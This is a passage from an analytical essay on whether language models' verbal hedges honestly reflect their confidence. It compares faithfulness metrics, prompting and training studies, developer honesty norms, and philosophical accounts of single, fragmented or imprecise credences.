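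For the leading commercial models, the evidence can't separate the three explanations, because outside researchers can't change the models' activations. Good performance doesn't settle the question, since a readout and a calibrated imitator could both achieve it. Stated confidence did very well in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, but asking again with an equivalent prompt moved the confidence for 4–9% of the answers across a cutoff of 0.8. In a small test on biographies, confidence was only modestly higher for claims that the evidence supported than for claims it contradicted. Outside researchers could still test a commercial model by rewriting its answer without changing the meaning, or by asking an equally capable model to rate the same answer. If the second model's ratings predicted the first model's errors as well as the first model's own confidence did, there would be little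 reason to think that this confidence reflected information available only to the first model.

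## Which signal must a hedged assertion match to be honest?

People who use a language model seldom see a confidence score. They see hedged assertions, such as "The Limpopo probably reaches the sea in Mozambique", which combine a claim with words indicating how strongly the speaker is committed to it. The four signals in the running example range from 0.45 to 0.92, so "I'm almost certain", "probably" and "I'm not sure" would each fit at least one of them.

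Three norms could decide between the phrases:

- Sincerity: the hedge should match the speaker's credence.
- Reliability: the hedge should match how often the speaker is right about such claims.
- Consistency: the hedge should match the confidence on which the speaker would act.

Suppose a doctor is 90% sure of her diagnoses, but they are right only 60% of the time. When she tells a patient she is almost certain, she is sincere but unreliable. If she also refuses to start a treatment that makes sense whenever the diagnosis is at least 80% likely, her words don't match her actions either.

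Suppose the model is right about rivers like the Limpopo 64% of the time, and that it answers when the penalty for an error is one point but withholds its answer when the penalty is three. The confidence thresholds for answering under those penalties are 0.50 and 0.75, so the model acts as if its confidence lies between them. Reliability and consistency then both favor "probably". Sincerity favors "I'm almost certain" if the model's credence is its stated confidence or token probability, "probably" if it is the sampled frequency, and "I'm not sure" if it is the probe readout.

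### Measuring faithfulness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned the sincerity norm into a score. They split a response into assertions A₁ to Aₙ and compare two numbers for each:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |decisiveness(Aᵢ) − confidence(Aᵢ)|

Decisiveness is the probability that a listener would assign to the assertion after reading only the response, as estimated by another language model. To measure confidence, the researchers ask the original model the question 20 more times and take the share of new answers that don't contradict the assertion.

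Suppose listeners take "probably" to mean 70%, and 61 of 100 fresh answers about the Limpopo name Mozambique while 39 name other countries. The gap between decisiveness (0.70) and confidence (0.61) is 0.09, so faithfulness is 0.91. If the model wrote "The Limpopo is an African river that probably reaches the sea in Mozambique", the response would also assert that the river is African, with decisiveness and confidence both at 1. The average gap would halve to 0.045 and the score would rise to 0.955, although the hedge would be no better.

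Counting contradictions also differs slightly from counting agreement. If 10 of the 39 other answers were refusals, they would not contradict "Mozambique", and the confidence would be 0.71 instead of 0.61.

Yona and colleagues compare models by averaging the score so that each level of confidence counts equally. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5, which they treat as the baseline. They tested five GPT and Gemini models, now long out of date, on two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, the models never hedged and scored 0.52 to 0.57. When the prompt asked them to hedge uncertain answers, the best score was 0.70.

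That baseline is too low, because a model can beat it without paying any attention to its confidence. If every answer has the same decisiveness c, the average score is:

1 − (c² + (1 − c)²)/2

This gives 0.5 for a model that always sounds certain, 0.71 for one that always adds "probably", and 0.75 for one that always sounds half sure. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't show that a model hedges more when it is less confident. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence, even in their best cases.

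### The verdict depends on the signal

The researchers define the model's confidence as agreement among samples, and they note that other measures could take its place. In the Limpopo example, the choice of measure determines which hedge is faithful. The table assumes that listeners hear the three phrases as 95%, 70% and 40%.

| Hedge | Token probability (0.92) | Stated confidence (0.90) | Sampled frequency (0.61) | Probe readout (0.45) |
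|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm almost certain" | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| "Probably" | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "I'm not sure" | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The same thing happens with real models. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) asked four models to hedge their answers to questions about films, books and people, and scored the hedges against several signals.

| Model | Sampled agreement | P(True) | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
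|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Llama is the most faithful of the four models when its hedging is compared with sampled agreement, and the least faithful when it is compared with P(True). But the lowest scores are partly artefacts. If all levels of confidence counted equally, even the worst possible hedging would score 0.25, so a score of 0.07 means the confidence readings covered only part of the scale, probably because P(True) was nearly always low.

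Liu, Yona and colleagues chose sampled agreement for their main experiments because other researchers use it widely and because the alternatives fitted the models' hedges poorly. The second reason is circular if the aim is to test whether hedges match the model's confidence, because it means choosing the measure that the hedges match best. They also rejected stated confidence as "external" and subjective, although sampled answers are outputs too.

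### Prompting models to hedge

*MetaFaith*, a much larger test than the one in 2024, covered 16 models and 10 datasets. Without instructions to hedge, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple instructions for each dataset, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts that described the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. These prompts raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple instruction. People preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time.

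Much of the gain came from the examples of hedges. On the questions about films, books and people, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the simple instruction, 0.68 to 0.69 with prompts that dealt only with hedging, and 0.75 with the full prompts. None of the four models in this comparison scored above 0.75, which a model would get by always sounding half sure. So some of the improvement could come from hedging more often, whether or not the hedges are in the right places.

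A hedge can be faithful in this sense and still be unreliable. Liu, Yona and colleagues compared faithfulness with calibration error across datasets and prompts. The correlation ranged from −0.31 to 0.58, depending on the model. In models with a positive correlation, hedges matched the samples better on the datasets and prompts where the samples were a worse guide to the truth.

### Do models have their own meanings for hedges?

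A low score could also mean that a model uses words differently from people. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever 90% of its samples agreed, a reader would misunderstand it at first but could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026). For each hedge a model used, they averaged the sampled agreement of the sentences containing it.

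Within one dataset, these averages predicted the agreement for new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Applying the averages from one dataset to another raised the error to between 0.12 and 0.29. A listener who had learned what a model meant by "perhaps" in science questions could therefore misread it in history questions.

The hedges also differed little from one another. For GPT-5, the standard deviation of the averages was 16% of their mean. If the mean were 0.80, most hedges' averages would lie within about 0.13 of it, making it hard to distinguish "possibly" from "almost certainly".

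The models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but largely because "no hedge" was counted as one of the options. Without that option, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though it hardly changed for a small Qwen model. For most models, then, a listener can learn more from whether the model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

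Liu and Cohan also tried a *MetaFaith*-style prompt on four models, and in all four the hedges differed even less in sampled agreement. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. This supports the suspicion that such prompts improve faithfulness scores partly by making models sound less certain in general.

### Training hedges to match repeated answers

Training has produced a closer match than prompting. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues first trained a model to put a confidence number on each sentence, rewarding numbers close to the sampled agreement. Another model then rewrote the response, replacing the numbers with hedges.

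The new element is a reward for self-assessment. The model predicts what share of its confidence numbers are close to the sampled agreement, and the program computes:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If the model predicts 0.9 and the actual share is 0.5, Z is 0.84. When a response is more faithful than the average of the model's other attempts, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of that response's training signal by 1 + Z, which is 1.84 here and would be 2 with a perfect prediction. Training therefore favors faithful responses most when the model also judged their faithfulness correctly.

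The table gives scores averaged over ten datasets, using a revised version of the measure. The training used only 2,000 questions from one of those datasets.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback | After rewriting as hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with *MetaFaith* prompts. Llama's gain may be partly an artefact, because its ten scores before training are identical to those in *MetaFaith*, which used the older version of the measure. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem. Both trained models also scored above 0.75, and on the questions used for the plots, their stated confidence followed sampled agreement at both low and high levels, which a constant hedge couldn't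 do.

The researchers rewarded correct answers and calibration as well as sincerity. In Llama, metacognitive feedback made the numbers more faithful than ordinary reinforcement learning did but gave a worse Brier score (0.26 against 0.20). Liu, Caciularu and colleagues consider some trade-off between faithfulness and calibration unavoidable and leave the choice to whoever deploys the model.

### Honest, or only matched to a signal

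Researchers could train one copy of a model to hedge according to its sampled frequency and another to hedge according to a probe. When asked about the Limpopo, the first copy might write "probably" and the second "I'm not sure", and each could get a nearly perfect faithfulness score on the signal it was trained to match. At most one of them would be sincere, unless the training also gave the copies different beliefs about the river. We couldn't tell which from the score, because it measures agreement with whatever signal the researchers chose.

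People also learn to hedge through correction. A child who says "definitely" and turns out to be wrong learns to say "maybe", and we don't call her insincere, because we assume that she has doubts and that the word comes to express them. We can't take this for granted with a language model, because its hedges could match its record only because it has learned to hedge on the kinds of question it answers inconsistently.

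*Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, a forum post about how Anthropic's model Claude describes its own nature, similarly distinguishes uncertainty that is part of a model's beliefs from uncertainty that training has only taught it to express. As an example of training that changes only what a model says, the post mentions censored Chinese models that don't believe their own denials.

Training can also change the signal instead of the hedge. A model that answers "Mozambique" 61% of the time could become faithful either by learning to state 61% or by learning to give the same answer every time and state 100%. The faithfulness formula rewards both changes equally, although the plots by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues count against the second explanation for their results.

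Steering could provide better evidence of sincerity. If steering a trained model towards doubt made it both hedge more and become less willing to act on its answer, the hedge would depend on something that plays part of the role of a credence. Without such evidence, the training results show only that models can learn to describe how consistently they answer, which is useful but a weaker achievement than honesty.

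### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its model should behave, combines two of the norms under the heading "Calibrated". Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and it should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". The first requirement is about how reliable Claude's beliefs are, and the second is about whether its words match them. If Claude's confidence is calibrated, a single hedge can satisfy both. If it isn't, the second requirement favors the sincere hedge over the reliable one.

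The section on honesty doesn't specify whether the confidence that Claude "actually has" is a token probability, a sampled frequency or a state in its activations. It does require that Claude's final response not contradict its completed reasoning. If Claude's reasoning ended undecided between two countries, answering "Mozambique" without a hedge would break this rule. Claude can't avoid the problem by hedging everything, because the document also treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. These rules cover only sincere assertions, so Claude may drop its hedges in a persuasive essay requested by a user.

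OpenAI's *Model Spec* (April 2025 version) gives a more practical reason for hedging. It lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, alongside giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. This reason is closest to the reliability norm, since a hedge reduces harm only if it appears where errors are likely. The passage doesn't name an internal quantity either.

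*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules in an earlier version of the Model Spec, from 2025, by level of authority. "Express uncertainty" was a guideline, meaning a default that context can override, while "Do not lie" had the stronger user level. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

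### How listeners understand hedges

A sincerely chosen hedge can still mislead, because people attach different probabilities to the same words. If a model uses "probably" to mean 60% and its user takes it to mean 85%, the user overestimates the model's confidence. Anthropic forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements, which suggests that the usual interpretation of a hedge matters as well as the intended one. Yona and colleagues account for this in their measure by defining decisiveness from the listener's perspective.

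Decisiveness is also hard to measure. Liu, Yona and colleagues compared automatic ratings of decisiveness with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.67 for their own method and 0.21 for the method from 2024. A low faithfulness score may therefore arise because the rating method misjudged a hedge or because the model chose a poor one.

Models also struggle to choose the right words when the number is known. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer. The models had to describe each event's likelihood with one of seven phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but they sometimes used a weaker phrase for a higher probability. They did even worse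 at describing how uncertain the prediction was, which differs from how likely the event is because an estimate of 65% can rest on a lot of data or very little.

Giving the models the exact figures, rather than having them derive the figures from data, made them less sensitive to the topic but didn't solve the problem. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in putting numbers into words. A model with perfect access to its own credence could still fail to convey it. Writing "about 60%" would avoid part of the problem, but the reader would still need to know what the 60% refers to.

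### Arguments for and against each norm

Yona and colleagues defend sincerity with a thought experiment in which a model trained on conspiracy theories is very confident in a false claim. To be calibrated, the model would have to say that it thinks the claim is true but is really not sure, which would misrepresent its confidence. Sincerity also helps people who supervise models, because they can't find and correct a mistaken belief if the model's words hide it.

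One objection is that a sincere conspiracy theorist still misleads people. A defender can answer that listeners need both a sincere report and a warning about the speaker's record. But the model can't easily give both. If it said "I'm almost certain, but I'm usually wrong about this", a listener could fairly ask why it was still almost certain, so the warning works better if it comes from the developer.

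Yona and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that calibration would make hedging useless for a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because it would have to hedge them all equally. But if nothing in such a model separates right from wrong answers, its sampled frequencies don't either. Hedges that followed those frequencies would vary from answer to answer, and a user would naturally take the variation as advice about which answers to check. Equal hedges would at least avoid suggesting a difference in reliability that doesn't exist.

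The main attraction of reliability is that it helps the reader decide what to do. Someone planning a trip to the mouth of the Limpopo wants to know whether to check a map, not what the model's inner state is. But reliability depends on which answers are counted. The model might be right 70% of the time when it states 0.90, 64% of the time about African rivers, and 50% of the time when the probe gives 0.45. All three figures can be correct, and they support different hedges. The best available solution is to use all the evidence together, as a forecaster would, which in practice means making the estimate outside the model.

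Such an estimate can be sincere if the speaker comes to accept it, as the doctor would if she read her hospital's records and believed them. A developer could put a model's record in its prompt. For its estimate to be sincere, the model would have to lower its confidence and not just repeat the figure. We could check this by testing whether it also became less willing to act on its answer.

Outsiders can test consistency without a theory of credence or an answer key. Consistency also matters when a model acts for someone, because a user who reads "I'm not sure" doesn't expect the agent to book a flight based on that answer.

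But actions depend on more than confidence. If hedges had to match behavior alone, the models that kept answering at every RiskEval penalty should have said they were at least 99% certain of every answer, so a reckless model could satisfy the norm by overclaiming. A defender of the norm would find the penalty at which the model changes its decision and base the hedge on the confidence this implies, as in the Limpopo example. This works only if the model responds to penalties, since otherwise its behavior gives no definite confidence for the hedge to match.

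### Disclosing the conflict

A model could report more than one signal instead of choosing between them: "I'd put this at 90%, but only about six in ten fresh attempts give the same answer, so check a map." Both numbers can be accurate even if nobody knows which is closer to what the model believes, because the statement reports them as two measurements and doesn't present either as the model's true credence.

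The model normally can't see the second measurement, because it takes many runs. A model that wrote "six in ten" without this information would be making the figure up, which is worse than an imperfect hedge. The application around the model would have to collect the extra samples and either pass on the result or add the notice itself.

Users may also not know what to do with two numbers, and they would soon ignore a warning that appeared on every answer. The application could therefore disclose a conflict only when it affects a decision. The readings of 0.90 and 0.61 lead to different actions only when the penalty for an error is neither very low nor very high. A traveler choosing where to fly may well face such a penalty and should see both numbers. Someone filling in a crossword needs only "probably Mozambique", because an error there hardly matters.

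## Does the model have a single credence at all?

An application that reports two conflicting figures doesn't have to decide which is closer to what the model believes. But the model may not have one degree of belief for either figure to be close to. There are four main possibilities:

- The model has one credence, and each signal measures it imperfectly.
- The model has several credences, and each guides different tasks.
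- The model has a credence, but it has no exact value.
- The model has no credence, only outputs and internal states that help people predict its errors and choices.

### One credence behind every signal

If the model has one credence, each signal is a measurement of it with its own bias and error:

signalᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ · z + eᵢ

Here z is the credence, aᵢ and bᵢ set the signal's level and scale, and eᵢ is an error independent of z and of the other signals' errors. Readings of 0.92 and 0.45 could then come from the same z.

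The main argument for this view is that one number can account for many outputs. Smolin and Wilder's statistical model assumes that a language model's 16 outputs about a case are independent of one another once z, the hidden number for that case, is fixed. Any connection between the language model's estimate of a patient's risk and its decision to screen her therefore has to run through z. Allowing a more flexible relationship between z and the outputs didn't noticeably improve the predictions, and neither did adding a second hidden number per case.

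The single number also predicted decisions in new settings. Smolin and Wilder fitted their model to decisions that presented the stakes in two ways, such as bets and probability thresholds, then predicted decisions that used a third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted decisions in a third. For the most capable language models, the AUROC of these predictions was close to 1. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, reports that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions about what they believe.

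The main difficulty for the single-credence view is how much error it has to assume. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and token-probability confidence across individual questions. If both signals measured one credence equally well, it would account for 13.5% of the variation in each, and the other 86.5% would be error. Part of the error arises because scores cluster near the top of the scale. Smolin and Wilder tested only written answers, so their results don't remove the difficulty.

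The view also has to specify when the model has the credence. In another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments, two models wrote five separate passages of reasoning about each case and then stated a probability five times after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages. A defender of the view can reply that the reasoning changed the model's credence. The credence would then belong to the model together with a particular text in its context, not to its weights alone. Conflicts between signals count against this version of the view only if the signals were produced after the same text.

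### Several credences for different tasks

People can have beliefs that don't fit together because they use them on different occasions. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway tracks ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines that Lewis would point at right angles to the street if asked there which way was north, but along the tracks if asked on the train. No single map on which the street and the tracks are roughly parallel would explain both answers.

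Egan calls this kind of mind fragmented. In another of his examples, Lucille can't recall the name of the youngest child in *The Sound of Music*, but when someone asks whether it's Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Her failure to recall the name can be explained by a low credence in "Gretl", but explaining her "yes" takes a high one. Anyone who insists that she has a single credence has to say that one of the responses doesn't express her belief.

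*Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence* lists Robert Stalnaker and Tamar Gendler among the other philosophers who have defended versions of this idea. In a 2026 blog post, Wolfgang Schwarz finds it promising for cases such as a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate. The player knows the rules and can see the board, so they have the information they need but fail to access it.

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) turns the idea into a decision theory. It represents a person's state of mind as a table in which each row pairs a type of situation with a coherent set of credences. The person should maximize expected utility using the row for her current situation. Elga and Rayo's example is a crossword solver who can spell "dreamt" but can't think of a word ending in "MT". Her credence that "dreamt" ends in "MT" is high when someone mentions the word and low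 when she is staring at the blanks.

These philosophers were writing about people, but Lucille's responses resemble a familiar conflict between a model's signals. A model might have a credence of 0.61 in Mozambique when it generates a country, and 0.90 when it rates the answer "Mozambique". Wang and Stengel-Eskin similarly found that Qwen3 8B often gave its highest rating to an answer other than the one it was most likely to generate.

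Suggestibility could produce the same split, but it would lead to different responses to wrong answers. Lucille would say no if someone asked whether the youngest child was called Liesl, whereas a suggestible person might say yes to both names. In Matta and colleagues' tests, one model's stated confidences in rival answers added up to about 6, which looks more like suggestibility than recognition.

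If a model is fragmented, its signals should agree when they come from the same kind of task and differ between kinds. Information it uses in one task should also become available in another when the prompt brings it up, as hearing "Gretl" does for Lucille.

The main difficulty is that the view can be made to fit any set of outputs. Elga and Rayo acknowledge the worry that, if the situations are too narrow, the table becomes a "laundry-list" of separate dispositions. A table with one row for every prompt would match all of a model's outputs without predicting any of them. Researchers would have to choose a few broad situations in advance, such as producing an answer, judging one and acting on one, and then test whether the credence inferred from some prompts in a situation predicts the model's responses to other prompts there.

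### A credence without an exact value

A voter might put her candidate's chance of winning somewhere between 0.60 and 0.65 without thinking any number in that range better than the others. Philosophers call such a credence imprecise and represent it as a set of probabilities. A model's credence in Mozambique could also be a range.

A more radical idea is that it may be neither true nor false that someone believes a claim. Egan points to Eric Schwitzgebel's work on "in-between belief" as another response to cases like Lucille's. On this approach, believing a claim means having a whole set of dispositions, such as asserting it, relying on it and being surprised if it turns out false. Someone with only some of these dispositions is in between believing and not believing. Once we have described what she would say and do, there may be no further fact about whether she believes the claim. Egan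 leaves open how far this differs from fragmentation, since fully describing such a person raises many of the same questions.

The best argument for inexact credences is that a model's behavior may not point to one number. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' choices varied in an orderly way with the inferred credence, but the level at which they switched from no to yes depended on the wording. The models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but may not hold them as probabilities. The reluctance to bet could also be risk aversion, as it was for some of the students who bet sweets.

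If a model's credence is imprecise, its choices should be settled when the penalty for an error is very low or very high, and unsettled in between. If the range for Mozambique were 0.45 to 0.92, the model should answer when the penalty is below 0.8 and abstain when it is above 11.5. Between those values its credence wouldn't favor either choice, so irrelevant details could determine whether it answers, and slightly raising the reward for a right answer might not change its choice.

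A range of credences is hard to tell apart from an exact credence with noisy choices, because both produce a mixture of answering and abstaining. With noise, the share of answers should fall steadily as the penalty for wrong answers rises, whereas with a range it could stay level across a band of penalties and change only near the edges. Researchers could look for a level stretch by running the model many times at each penalty, but a level stretch could also have a cause other than credence, such as a fixed tendency to answer a certain share of questions.

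The spread of the four signals isn't necessarily the range of the model's credence, because it includes measurement error. If nothing in the model's behavior justifies a credence of exactly 0.61, it is unclear what would justify limits of exactly 0.45 and 0.92. A model could also be both imprecise and fragmented. Elga and Rayo allow for this by letting each row of their table contain a set of probabilities.

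### Useful numbers but no credence

People can use confidence signals without assuming that the model believes anything, just as a weather service can use barometer readings to forecast rain without assuming that the barometer has beliefs. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence do mean that it has credences, but that doesn't show that models have them.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model has a single credence. It argues that language models have no separate, explicit record of what they believe. Features for belief, intent, truthfulness and following instructions overlap in the same activations, and a small change of context can redirect the output without any belief change that an observer could track. This makes a credence hard to read or edit, but it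 doesn't show that there isn't one, because overlapping signals can still be separable. Herrmann and Levinstein instead test a model's representations against four standards. If no representation meets all four, they think it probably isn't useful to describe the model as having beliefs.

If a model has no credence, we shouldn't expect one hidden number to connect many kinds of output. Researchers would have to learn separately how each signal relates to each task. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study partly fit this description, because predictions about them became much less accurate in new domains and with new ways of presenting the stakes. The main difficulty for the view that there is no credence is that the same predictions succeeded for the best models.

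If a skeptic accepts that success and calls z a useful summary of behavior, they disagree with an interpretationist about little except the word "belief". They disagree more substantially with a mentalist, who requires an internal cause.

### What the leftovers can show

We can test the idea of a single underlying state in two ways. If it is right, changing the state should move all the signals together, and whatever is left of a signal after removing the state's influence should predict nothing.

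Researchers can't remove the state itself, only another signal that measures it. Suppose signals A and B both equal the credence z plus an independent error, and that z and the two errors vary equally. The best linear prediction of A from B is B/2, which leaves:

A − B/2 = z/2 + e₁ − e₂/2

Half of z remains in the leftover, so the leftover still has a correlation of 0.41 with the credence. The leftover would help predict any decision that depends on z, even though the model has only one credence.

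*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that the leftover part of stated confidence predicted abstention but not correctness. Imperfect measurement can explain why the leftover part predicted abstention, but not easily why it failed to predict correctness, since what remained of an accurate credence should have predicted both. These results therefore fit poorly with the simplest version of the one-credence view, an accurate estimate plus random error.

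A less accurate single credence could fit the results if it drove both stated confidence and abstention, while token probabilities also reflected evidence that the credence left out. The leftover part of stated confidence would then predict abstention but not correctness. The signals also overlapped in predicting abstention. When the researcher combined two kinds of stated confidence with token probabilities, a median of 45% of what they explained was shared between signals. The more informative kind of stated confidence alone contributed a median of 34%, and token probabilities alone contributed 11%.

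With all four signals for the same answers, researchers could run a stronger test. If the signals share only one cause and their errors are independent, their correlations must satisfy:

r₁₂ · r₃₄ = r₁₃ · r₂₄ = r₁₄ · r₂₃

For example, if the signals have correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 with the credence, all three products equal 0.216. Unequal products would mean that some signals share something the others lack. Psychologists use the same reasoning to check whether several test scores reflect one ability. But equal products wouldn't prove that the shared cause is a credence, since it could be the difficulty of the questions.

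### Do the signals move together?

Intervening on the model avoids that problem. If steering changes a single credence that all the signals reflect, the signals should change in roughly the same ratio whichever intervention is used, except near the ends of a scale. For example, if one intervention raises stated confidence by 0.20 and token-probability confidence by 0.10, another that raises stated confidence by 0.30 should raise token-probability confidence by about 0.15.

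The backtracking experiments by Cheng and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. In Olmo 3 32B, steering along the confidence direction changed the rating by about 8 points per unit change in the probability of backtracking, while steering along the commitment direction changed it by only about 2 points. A single state can't explain both ratios if the two directions act on it in the same way, but it could if the commitment direction acts later, on the choice of words such as "Wait".

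Imperfect measurement of a single credence could produce the steering results from Gemma 4, even though they seem to show two separate influences on abstention. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reports that the directions for stated and token-probability confidence had a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. After the researcher removed what the two directions shared, steering along each remainder still changed abstention. Suppose there is a single credence direction, the two measured directions each have a cosine of 0.63 with it, and everything else in them is irrelevant. They would then have a cosine of 0.40 with each other. Each remainder would still have a cosine of 0.41 with the credence direction, so steering along either one would change the same credence.

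The nearly perpendicular directions in that study belonged to probes for correctness and abstention, not to two confidence signals, so they aren't evidence against a single credence either.

### Several dimensions in one credence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* concludes that stated confidence and token probabilities each reflect only part of a multidimensional state inside the model. When the researchers predicted either signal from Gemma's activations just before it answered, adding the other signal barely improved the prediction. They propose that one component of this state is tied to producing an answer and another to evaluating it, though they don't claim to have located two mechanisms.

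A state with several dimensions can still be one credence. Specifying someone's confidence in each of four possible answers to a question takes three independent numbers, since the four must add up to 1. Credences can also differ in firmness. Someone may have a credence of 0.5 in heads both for a coin she has tested a thousand times and for one she has never seen, but ten heads in a row should change her credence much only for the second coin.

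The number of credences depends on how the model uses the components. Suppose the component tied to producing an answer is 0.90 and the one tied to evaluating it is 0.50. If the model weights them equally in every task, it always acts on 0.70 and has one credence. If it gives the first component three quarters of the weight when it answers and one quarter when it rates itself, it uses 0.80 for answering and 0.60 for rating itself, which would be fragmentation even though the components are the same.

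Researchers could estimate the weights of the two signals in one task and test them in another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows that both signals help predict abstention, with and without an instructed threshold. Both tasks involve abstaining, so the result doesn't show whether the weights would be the same when a model backtracks or places a bet.

### A firm answer, a refusal and 60%

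A woman who sincerely says that a bridge is safe but won't cross it could be consistent. Suppose her credence that the bridge will hold is 0.999, and she values crossing safely at 1 and falling at −10,000. Crossing then has an expected value of about −9, so she is right not to cross, and she can still reasonably call the bridge safe.

The cost of a fall can't be her reason for refusing to cross if she happily sends her children across. If she also refuses to cross other high bridges, including one she has inspected herself, she is probably afraid of heights, and her refusal is weak evidence of her credence that this bridge is safe.

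Suppose a model answers, without hedging, that the Limpopo reaches the sea in Mozambique, but declines when its user asks it to book a flight there. Asked how sure it is, it gives 60%. A single credence of 0.6 explains most of this. Mozambique is the model's best guess, and answering has a positive expected score as long as the penalty for an error is less than 1.5 times the reward for a right answer. Booking the flight may not meet that condition, because a mistaken booking may do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Only the missing hedge needs another explanation, such as a habit of giving short answers.

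The case becomes difficult if the model's choices stay the same when the stakes change. Suppose it still answers when the loss from an error is nine times the gain from a right answer, which makes sense only if its credence is at least 90%. Suppose it also refuses to book when the loss from a mistake would be only half the gain from success, which makes sense only if its credence is below one third. No single credence fits both choices, and the stated 60% fits neither.

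| View | Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One credence | The credence is 0.6, but the model misjudged the stakes | State the costs and the threshold in the prompt; both choices should now fit 0.6 |
| Several credences | The model uses a high credence to answer and a low one to book | Put its answer and its reasons in front of it before it decides on the booking; the choices should come closer together |
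| No exact value | The credence is a range, and irrelevant details decide the choices | Vary the wording and repeat; the choices should vary too |
| No credence | Each response follows its own habit | Ask about a place the model always gets right; it should still refuse to book and may still state 60% |

Egan's account of a friend's mistake supports the test for several credences. When a power cut turned off the friend's television, the friend went upstairs to check email on a computer. The friend knew the computer also needed power but didn't use that knowledge until it failed to start. A reminder would have prevented the mistake, whereas reminding a woman who is afraid of heights that the bridge is sound may not get her across.

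Even if a reminder brings the model's choices closer together, the model may have copied the reminder instead of recovering something it already believed. Testing the model with a misleading reminder would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that only copies would follow the misleading reminder too.

The stated 60% may also be a full belief about a probability rather than a weak belief about Mozambique. Philosophers disagree about whether a degree of confidence is part of the attitude or part of what the person believes. On the second view, someone who is 60% confident fully believes that the probability is 60%. A model could report such a belief after working out how often it is right about rivers, while a different state guides its answers and bookings. The model would then have two beliefs with different contents, not two credences in the same claim.

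### Choosing one number to report

The choice between these views matters little to a traveler who wants to know whether the answer is right. Under any of them, the application can reasonably show the model's success rate on similar questions, as long as it doesn't present that rate as the model's belief.

The choice matters more to someone who wants a number for what the model believes. If the model has one credence, it makes sense to put the signals on a common scale and average them. Averaging four signals with independent errors of equal size halves the error of a single reading. If the model has several credences, the average may describe none of them, just as the average of the two directions Lewis would have pointed for north is one he would never have pointed. It is then better to use the credence for the task in question. Someone who wants to know whether an agent will book the flight,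 for example, should measure its confidence in a decision as close as possible to that one.

If the model's credence is imprecise, the accurate report is a range. If a form accepts only one number, reporting the midpoint of 0.45 and 0.92, about 0.69, is a convention. If the model has no credence to report, the form should collect an estimate of accuracy instead.

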